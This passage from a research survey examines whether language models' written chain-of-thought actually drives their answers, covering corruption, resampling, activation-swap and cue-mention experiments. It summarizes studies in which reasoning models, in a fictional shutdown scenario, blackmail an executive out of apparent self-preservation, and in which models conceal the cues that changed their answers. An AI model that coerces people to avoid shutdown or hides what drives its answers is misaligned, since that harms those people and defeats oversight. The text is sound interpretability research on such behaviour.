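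A model can fail to qualify as a causal chain because it is good at repairing errors. Experiments that alter a single reasoning step suggest that how often the change affects the answer depends on the problem's difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that changing a number led the small model Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. They point out that a model may ignore a corrupted step even if its original reasoning accurately described how it solved the problem.

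The type of corruption also matters. Bao and colleagues negated statements at the end of the reasoning because doing so at the beginning or in the middle had no significant effect. Shuffling the steps or mixing up names usually made the models start a new line of reasoning. They chose corruptions that the models would follow, which is sensible for an experiment, but it means that an arrow shows only that the model follows some changes to the reasoning, not necessarily all.

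Finally, all these experiments leave the question unchanged. The lack of an arrow from Instruction to Answer shows at most that rewording the instruction or suggesting a wrong answer made no difference. The model may still compute its answer directly from the question. DeepSeek-R1 got 65.2% of its multiplications right with corrupted reasoning steps, so it must have used either the question or its intact thinking. Corrupting the thinking and the reasoning steps together would help separate these explanations, because the model may rely on either one when only the other is corrupted.

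An edit to a model's written reasoning can also make an action more probable without changing what the model does, so a test that looks only at actions can miss the effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, on a task where they had to leave locked files alone. Changing "locked" to "unlocked" in an agent's finished reasoning made the command to move the file about 67 times as probable for Qwen3-8B and 4.5 times as probable for Qwen3.5-9B, but neither agent moved a locked file after the edit. In one case, the edited reasoning listed the file as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, so the rest of the reasoning may have outweighed the edit.

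### When the reasoning and the prompt disagree

A better test gives the model written reasoning and a prompt that support different answers. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, used questions that come with paragraphs containing the answer. They edited the paragraphs to support another answer, for example by changing a comedian's birthplace, and had models write reasoning from each version. Then they paired the reasoning from one version with the paragraphs from the other. As in an interchange intervention, each hypothesis predicts a particular answer, whereas in tests with corrupted reasoning, the hypothesis that the answer depends on the reasoning predicts only that accuracy will fall.

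They requested the answer in two ways. In a continuation, the model carried on from the old reasoning, which appeared as its own thinking. In a separate request, the model received the reasoning and the paragraphs as text from the user. The table gives results for HotpotQA, one of their two sets of questions. The middle columns show the accuracy gained from the reasoning when it agreed with the paragraphs, and the last two show how often the model followed the paragraphs when the two disagreed.

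| Model | Gain, continuation | Gain, separate request | Followed paragraphs, continuation | Followed paragraphs, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |

When the reasoning and the paragraphs disagreed, the models mostly followed the reasoning in a continuation and the paragraphs in a separate request. For two of the three models, most of this difference came from the order of the text, since the reasoning came last in a continuation and the paragraphs came last in a separate request. Testing the models by removing the reasoning would suggest that they used it about equally in both settings.

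How much the answer depends on the reasoning also varies with how the experimenter prompts the model, which is a serious problem for assigning one causal graph to each model and task. GPT-3.5's addition scores may be an example. It got 67.4% right when it wrote the reasoning and the answer together, but 78.2% when Bao and colleagues gave its reasoning back to it and asked for the answer.

Li and colleagues also found that the last line of the reasoning accounted for most of its benefit to accuracy. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line gave accuracy within 2 points of the full text, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. This supports the suspicion about copying on GSM8K. An answer can depend heavily on the written reasoning because the model copies the conclusion from it, so this dependence doesn't show how the model reached that conclusion.

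The pattern also appears in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, which followed the paragraphs in 58.4% of conflicts, even with separate requests. Removing its reasoning changed 23.9% of its answers, while removing all the paragraphs changed only 6.9%.

A model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning when no one has edited that reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes tests in which prompts pressured Qwen3-32B to change its answers. On one set of questions, it gave in 12.0% of the time. In about half of those cases, the reasoning it had just written still reached the right answer, so the pressure must have affected the answer by some route other than the reasoning's conclusion. For this count, a separate run of Qwen3-32B identified what each text had concluded. That run saw neither the question nor the correct answer, so it could not simply fill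 in the right one.

### The effect of training

Fu and colleagues also compared models before and after different kinds of training. The effects below are relative effects, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Effect of reasoning | Effect of instruction | Ideal chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 40.3% | 16.2% | 2 | 57.2% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 50.0% | 9.2% | 3 | 59.8% |
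| GPT-3.5, four examples | 47.3% | 5.7% | 2 | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5, eight examples | 47.3% | 10.0% | 3 | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base model | 39.9% | 36.9% | 3 | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on instructions | 32.4% | 39.4% | 0 | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 30.1% | 19.7% | 1 | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 | 62% |

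Worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5's answers depend slightly more on the reasoning and less on the instruction, though adding more than two brought no clear further benefit.

For Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on instructions weakened the effect of reasoning. Preference training, which steers a model towards responses that a judge prefers, weakened it slightly more, but also seemed to halve the effect of the instruction, from 39.4% to 19.7%. This apparent halving comes mostly from the addition task. The base model got only 1 of 500 additions right, and got that one wrong when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, which counts as a relative effect of 100%. The fine-tuned model also scored 100%, because all 15 of its right answers changed to wrong ones. The preference-trained model had no right answers, so it scored 0%. Without addition, the averages are similar, at 24.3% for the base model,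 27.3% for the fine-tuned model and 23.7% for the preference-trained model.

Distillation made little difference to the graphs. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than the instruction-tuned version (84% versus 76%), but both had three ideal chains.

RLVR produced the largest increase in ideal chains, from one to four, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it strengthens genuine causal reasoning. Their figures support a narrower claim. The average effect of reasoning fell slightly, and the new chains appeared because a wrong suggestion no longer had a significant effect on three tasks. On one of these, a logic test called LogiQA, the suggestion's effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On the addition task, it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. Still, two of the three improved tasks were logic problems, although the RLVR training had used only math, so greater resistance to misleading suggestions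 seems to carry over to some new tasks.

A separate test supports RLVR more directly. Fu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to MATH500, a set of math problems. For instance, they added a = 7 and b = −5 to a problem about a function f(x) that contains neither letter. A model that tends to use every number in a problem will do worse on the altered problems. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 39% in relative terms before RLVR and by about 17% afterwards. They also trained the same base model on the same data by distillation and by RLVR. The distilled model did better than the RLVR model on the original problems but worse on the altered ones.

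They also report that models with more ideal chains tended to lose less accuracy on the altered problems, with a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065). This is weak evidence. The p-value is consistent with a calculation based on eight points, which would include the two models' starting points, where both changes are zero by definition.

Other experiments found that RLVR can make reasoning matter less. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and the full reasoning has T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

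CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the answer was already about as likely before the model wrote its reasoning as afterwards.

RLVR lowered this causal importance score on 19 of 40 tasks for Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the tasks apparently didn't require written reasoning. Where the reasoning after training was both unimportant and too vague for another model to work out the answer from it, training the model to answer directly gave about the same accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy was higher when the model was trained with reasoning, by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't encourage a model to use written steps it doesn't need. Yu and colleagues were able to raise the score by rewarding causal importance as well.

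Cutting reasoning short removes computation as well as content, because a model does more processing for every token it writes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore argues that a convincing test must change what the steps say while keeping the amount of computation fixed. This matters most for high scores, because either loss could have changed the answer. A low score is easier to interpret, since it means that neither loss changed the answer much.

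Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They counted a response as faithful if the reasoning and the answer were consistent with each other, both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models met this standard 50.3% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after fine-tuning lowered the rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

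Under this definition, a model fails even if it points out the inserted error and returns to its original answer, because its conclusion hasn't changed. Most failures, however, were inconsistencies, such as dropping the flawed argument without comment or giving an answer that the reasoning didn't support. Dropping a flawed argument without comment misleads readers, but it may also mean the model has become better at recognizing bad arguments. Han and colleagues' score can't distinguish better problem solving from worse explanations, so the lower scores after RLVR could reflect either or both.

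## Which individual reasoning steps affect the answer?

Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25 and double the result. It writes "17 + 25 = 42", then "2 × 42 = 84", and answers 84. A researcher changes 42 to 43, deletes everything after it and has the model finish. If the model now answers 86, it used the written sum. If it answers 84, it may have corrected the error or never used the written sum. Any other answer, such as 71, suggests that the edit merely disrupted the model.

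Corrupting a whole chain of thought can't reveal which of its steps mattered. Testing a single step is harder than it looks, though, because later steps change with earlier ones. If the researcher changed 42 to 43 but left "2 × 42 = 84" in place, the model could copy 84 from the next line. The main procedures differ in what they do to the step and to the text after it:

| Procedure | What happens to "17 + 25 = 42" | What the model does next |
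|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The researcher cuts the text off before or after it | Answers at once |
| Corruption with a forced answer | 42 becomes 43, and the later text goes | Answers at once |
| Editing and regenerating | 42 becomes 43, and the later text goes | Writes the rest again, then answers |
| Resampling | The step and the later text go | Writes a step of its own and the rest, then answers |
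| Activation swap | The text still reads 42, but its activations come from a run that said 43 | Writes the rest, then answers |

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Early experiments mostly used the simplest intervention, which is to cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cutting off each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and asking for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

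Reasoning could also change answers without making them much more accurate. On the logic test LogiQA, accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, yet answers depended more on the reasoning text there than on any other test except AQuA.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model regenerated everything after it. On all eight tasks, this changed answers more often than truncation did. Some of the changes probably weren't caused by the mistakes, because regenerating the text involves new random sampling, and a model that gets 43% of AQuA right will often change its answer when resampled.

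An example from Lanham and colleagues shows why a changed answer is weak evidence that the model followed the edit. In the question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all people own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model correctly calculated 6% from this, but 6% was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the nearest option, but 7.2% was nearer. The test counts the answer as changed, although nothing in the edited text leads to 4.67%.

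Confidence gives a finer measure than the answer alone. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted the rest and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is

loss = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. A negative loss means that the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer. (They also divide both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this formula.)

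The tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 examples per task. On GSM8K, the school math problems, the average loss was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, which has logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma, even though all three models solved at least 99% of the puzzles.

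Ye and colleagues read Gemma's negative score as a sign that its reasoning is a rationalization that distracts it from an answer it has already computed. But a score of −52.5 means the text strongly affects the model's confidence, since the score would be about 0 if the text had no effect. The edits might also have helped by accident. A typical edit changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added negation could have pushed Gemma towards the right answer on puzzles where that answer was "False".

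The "decay" in the title refers to a step's position in the reasoning. Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through and then drops, so developers could cut the last part. The peaks they list for each model and task are more scattered, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the last step was the most influential, so there was no decay. They also acknowledge that, under their procedure, a small loss at a late step may mean either that the model doesn't use that step or that the intact steps before it were already enough for the answer.

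### When the model repairs the error

When a model rewrites the reasoning that follows an edited step, it may correct the edit. In *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), a program negated the first reasoning step of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the agent continue from there. Another language model then compared the new answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of math cases.

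These percentages are hard to rely on. The study describes a set of 500 queries but later refers to an audit of 30 reasoning traces. Thirty traces are too few to produce all three percentages, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more.

Khanzadeh's interpretation is a bigger problem. In one case, the first step was changed to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost exactly its original answer. Khanzadeh counts this as a violation of faithfulness and calls such reasoning theater. Yet he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and relied on its prior knowledge instead. An agent that reads a false claim, rejects it and gives the right answer is reasoning well. Because the negated step comes first, the agent also has all the remaining text in which to correct it, which may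 be why longer reasoning was associated with more similar answers on general knowledge questions.

Recent reasoning models are very good at such repairs. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

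- add a correct step written by another model
- paraphrase everything so far
- fill the current step with random characters
- replace the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- add a wrong step
- add a false mathematical fact
- replace the step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then finished its reasoning eight times. In most conditions, most of the eight answers were still right for nearly all problems. Two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Every model had already solved all the problems, so recovery was easier than it would be on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

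The answers hardly changed, but the reasoning did. One problem asked for a two-digit number, and the inserted Wikipedia paragraph was about slavery. The model remarked that this had nothing to do with its problem and went back to work. Normally about 15% of the sentences in these models' reasoning express doubt. The share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Reasoning also became longer. A Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled its length on average, though the increase ranged from 53% to 665% depending on the model. (Length is an imperfect sign of repair, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model.)

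An edit to a reasoning step can strongly affect the text that follows without changing the answer, because the model can correct the error. For example, if 42 is changed to 43 and the model then writes "wait, 17 + 25 is 42", the edit clearly affected the model's output, even though the final answer is still 84. The answer alone doesn't distinguish this model from one that ignored its own reasoning, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to read the text written after the edit. Corrections are harder to detect when the model doesn't write them out.

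Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether expressing doubt helps a model recover from changes to its reasoning. On the logic problems, they added the word "Wait" immediately after each change. When the change came early in the reasoning and was an unrelated train of thought, this raised the share of problems with mostly right answers by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was only about 1 point when the early change was a wrong step or a false fact, but those changes left less room for improvement.

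Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the loss of doubt made the models less accurate. That is plausible, but something else in the new wording may have caused the drop, because paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning so far, while the other changes affected only the latest step.

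The model that finished the reasoning affected the answers much more than the model that started it. When QwQ-32B continued the reasoning after a change, 97–99% of problems had mostly right answers, whichever of three models had started. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model continued it, the share was 65–68%. Whether an answer stays the same after a change therefore depends a lot on how capable the model is, so it is a poor basis for comparing how much different models rely on their reasoning.

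RFEval, the benchmark that inserts a flawed argument at the start of the reasoning, has the same difficulty. Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24.2%) and math (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). Math therefore looks like one of the areas where reasoning is least faithful, whereas in Lanham and colleagues' tests and in *Project Ariadne*, answers depended most on the reasoning in math.

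The definitions explain much of this conflict. A math problem usually has one right answer, and a good model will return to it after a flawed argument. RFEval counts this as a failure even if the model explains the correction. On a legal question, a model can more easily accept the flawed argument and defend another answer. Han and colleagues also attribute the low scores in math and code partly to corrections that the model makes without saying so. The benchmark would be more informative if it reported explained corrections separately.

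The scores also varied widely between models, from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, with no clear benefit from size. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 32.1% with 20 billion parameters and 27.5% with 120 billion. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often departed from the inserted argument as soon as they started writing, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models more often gave a final answer that didn't match their new reasoning. The inserted arguments were written by o3, whose style may differ more from some models' than from others', so some of the early departures may be reactions to unfamiliar text.

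### Steps that hide each other's effects

A model can also keep its answer without repairing anything, if another step contains the same information. Suppose the reasoning includes both "17 + 25 = 42" and "check: 25 + 17 = 42". Changing either line alone may have no effect, because the model can take 42 from the other. Testing the steps one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although changing both would change the answer. The backup attention heads described earlier cause the same problem inside a network.

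Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in all of them. Each time, they compare the probability of the model's original answer with the step intact and with its numbers altered:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

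As an invented example, suppose that with the first line intact, the probability of 84 is 0.98 if the checking step is intact and 0.96 if it is altered, an effect of 0.02. With the first line altered, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10, an effect of 0.60. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.31, whereas the usual test, which leaves the first line intact, would give only 0.02.

Even with this more generous test, many steps had almost no effect. In an updated version of the study that covers models from 2026, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. The figure was nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were self-checks, which look like careful reasoning.

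The test makes the model answer immediately after the step, so it misses any influence the step would have had on later reasoning. Changing numbers is also a poor way to test a sentence such as "let me try converting this to decimal". And if altering a number doesn't change the answer, the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

Removing many steps at once is a useful further check because redundant steps can't compensate for each other if all of them are gone. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning, its accuracy on MATH stayed nearly the same. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need many of its written steps once it has the rest, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the remaining steps without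 writing the others first.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps that still leads to the right answer. They used math problems that five reasoning models could solve only with written reasoning. For each solution, they did the following:

1. Delete any step that gives away the answer by itself.
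2. Find the shortest beginning of the reasoning that is enough for the right answer.
3. Remove steps from it one at a time. Keep a removal only if the model still answers correctly at least four times out of five and the shortened text is still fairly probable for that model.

On average, 18–31% of the steps in that beginning remained. Without the requirement that the text stay probable, the search could end with a few odd fragments that happen to produce the right answer.

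They chose the order of removal by measuring how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. Removing steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22–33% of them, and for one model on one of the two problem sets it left fewer steps than the measured order did. The two orders gave different results, whereas the order shouldn't make much difference if every solution had one fixed core of necessary steps. This suggests that many solutions contain several overlapping sets of steps that would each be enough, so whether a step counts as important depends partly on which others have already been removed.

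Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time using only activations from before the model had written any later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about which steps the model will need, though a probe can't establish that the model uses it.

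### Letting the model write its own alternative

Edited and shortened texts have a common weakness, which is that the model might never have written them. Resampling avoids this by having the model supply the alternative. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To test a sentence S, they did the following:

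1. Keep everything before S, and let the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation starts with some other sentence T.
2. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after S.
4. Compare the final answers.

The sentence's importance is

importance(S) = KL( answers when T differs from S ‖ answers after S )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. The comparison works like a randomized experiment. Given the text so far, only the random draw decides whether the model writes S or something else, so nothing earlier can act as a confounder. Because each continuation uses fresh draws, the method measures the average effect of writing S and does not replay one particular run.

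One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first led toward 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reached 19 had been falling until then, but this sentence raised it sharply.

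Making the model answer immediately would have missed this, because the sentence contains a plan but no result. Across 20 solutions to 10 hard problems, calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, while plans and changes of course looked more important under resampling. Both findings can be right, because a calculation may supply a number the answer needs, but the model will nearly always carry out that calculation once it has decided on a plan.

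Resampling can therefore give a step no importance even if the model uses it. When the step "17 + 25 = 42" is resampled, the model might write "17 + 20 + 5 = 42" instead and still answer 84. The step's importance would be 0, although the answer comes from the written sum. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, which ensured that its answers varied. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle answers that the model can reach by several routes, or errors that it later corrects.

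The removed idea may also come back later in the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample whenever it reappears, until it no longer does. They count how many rounds this takes, then measure the effect on the outcome. They used a fictional scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail.

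Sentences about self-preservation, such as one in which the model put its own survival above ethics, disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (a divergence of 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation did not drive the decision, but they note that they did not look inside the models.

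The result for self-preservation is informative because a model could easily commit blackmail without mentioning its survival. The result for plans is less informative because a model that sends a threatening email has usually written down a plan to do so. Continuations without such a plan therefore mostly contain no blackmail, and since the procedure keeps only those continuations, a large effect is almost automatic.

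They also measured how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Most sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

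The differences were smaller immediately after the insertion. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted in 11% of cases with its own sentences and in 25–28% with the others. It changed its plan in 67% and 62–65% of cases, respectively. The ready-made sentences may have had weaker effects because they were unfamiliar to the model, or because the doubts they expressed were more general, whereas a doubt the model produces at that point tends to concern the plan it is considering. In either case, a study that inserts ready-made text can easily underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

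### Swapping a step's activations

A researcher can test whether the model uses the step it actually wrote by keeping the text fixed and changing the activations at that step. Bogdan and colleagues tried a version of this by preventing all later text from attending to one sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), partly because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on each later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

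Blocking a step shows that something changed, but it doesn't predict a particular answer. In September 2026, Bhupatiraju published a comparison that does, using interchange interventions on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, two small models. The tasks are chains of lookups with invented names. The prompt lists facts of the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six of them, writing down the result of each step. The test of one step works like this:

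1. Change one fact in the prompt so that this step has a different result, and run the model.
2. Save the activations at the words where the model writes the new result.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, and put the saved activations in place of its own where it writes the original result.
4. Let it finish, and check whether it gives the answer that follows from the new result.

In the opening example, the text would still read 42, but from that layer on the model would process it as if it read 43. An answer of 86 would be strong evidence that the step affects the answer.

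Bhupatiraju swapped activations at the eighth of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, which produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 tests. Putting the same activations at a random other place produced it in 11.3%. Bhupatiraju then edited the text of the same steps and had the model continue, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In the matched comparison, text edits overstated the causal use of the steps by 11.4 percentage points. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the swap worked in 14.

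Text edits worked more often than swaps, by 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on problems with six. Swaps worked 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer problems. Bhupatiraju warns that text edits overstate a step's effect most on the easiest problems, where the reasoning looks most fluent.

The 11.4-point gap is better read as an upper limit on how much text edits overstate the model's use of reasoning steps, at least for this model and task, because the swap probably misses some cases in which the model uses a step. The swap replaces activations only from one layer onwards, so the earlier layers still process the original word, and information about it can still reach later text. In a control experiment, Bhupatiraju swapped the activations of the fact itself in the prompt, and the model gave the predicted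 answer only 83% of the time, even though it needs that fact to get the answer.

Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps. At the best middle layer, swaps gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of tests, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Text edits worked in 67.6% of tests overall and outperformed swaps by 9 to 19 points at every length. For this model, a successful text edit is weaker evidence that it used its written steps when the chain is longer.

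Both models followed an edited step far more often than the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested, which nearly always recovered from a wrong step. The lookup prompt asked for a fixed list of steps followed by an answer, so the models had little opportunity to revise a step, and because the names were invented, they couldn't use outside knowledge to detect an error. Math problems that a model solves at length, rechecking and correcting its steps, would be a harder test for activation swaps, because the model could detect the swapped value and recompute it.

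## Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Editing a reasoning step tests whether the answer depends on the text. Someone reading the reasoning may also want to know whether it mentions whatever decided the answer. Researchers usually test this with a pair of prompts:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a different option.
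3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to the cued option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) describe a question about which culture built temple mounds. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly chose "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought so. In one response, it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserted that the Hohokam were the mound builders, which counts as failing to mention the cue.

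A model can pass this test even if its answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. It might settle on Hohokam as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, then write an accurate remark about the professor that doesn't affect the answer. A model can also fail the test when its answer does depend on the reasoning. The professor's opinion might lead it to write a false claim about the Hohokam and base its answer on that claim, without mentioning the professor. Correcting the claim would then change the answer.

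### Correcting for chance

Some answers change for no particular reason, and there is no reason to expect a mention of a cue that had no effect. Suppose 120 answers switch to the cued option and 30 of the chains of thought mention the cue, a rate of 25%. If 20 of the switches would have happened anyway, and none of those mention the cue, then the cue caused 100 switches and the rate is 30/100 = 30%. In general,

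corrected rate = (M − m) / (S − s)

where S is the number of switches and M is how many of them mention the cue. The small letters are the same counts for switches that would have happened anyway. If 5 of the 20 chance switches had mentioned the cue in passing, the rate would be 25/100, the same as without the correction.

An analyst can estimate s by asking the questions again without the cue, but this gives only an upper limit. Fresh runs show how many answers would have been A but not which ones, as in the earlier example of 100 paired runs. So with m at zero, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 30%.

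Correcting for chance switches matters most when the cue is weak. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers about 1–5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the cue, compared with about 10–30% when the prompt contained one. Chance could therefore explain anywhere from 3% to half of the switches. If it explained half, a raw rate of 25% for mentioning the cue would become 50% after correction.

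### From GPT-3.5 to current models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer.

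Reasoning models mention cues more often than ordinary language models do. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model built on the same base. But R1's rate was 25% when the cue was a black square beside an option, and close to zero when the user asked "Are you sure?" after its first answer.

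Anthropic tested six kinds of cue later in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a cue changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are not corrected for chance. Comparable figures for the newest closed models are hard to get because their developers usually show only a summary of the reasoning.

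DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are detected. Young's main figures come from one language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Searching for keywords first, then asking three models about the unclear cases, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For the cue that gave a professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because the search accepted any reference to what the professor believed. R1's rates of 39%, 59% and 75% therefore shouldn't be read as a trend, since each comes from a different combination of cues and judges.

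### Cues that arrive through tools

In these tests, the cue is part of the user's message, but an agent may instead learn a user's preferences from emails or notes it retrieves with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared these two sources. In one scenario, a county board was about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it either stated the preference directly or left the model to infer it from raw material such as browsing history.

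They counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than counting mentions. All 15 open-weight models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. To measure how often a model followed a preference without saying so, they calculated

silent rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

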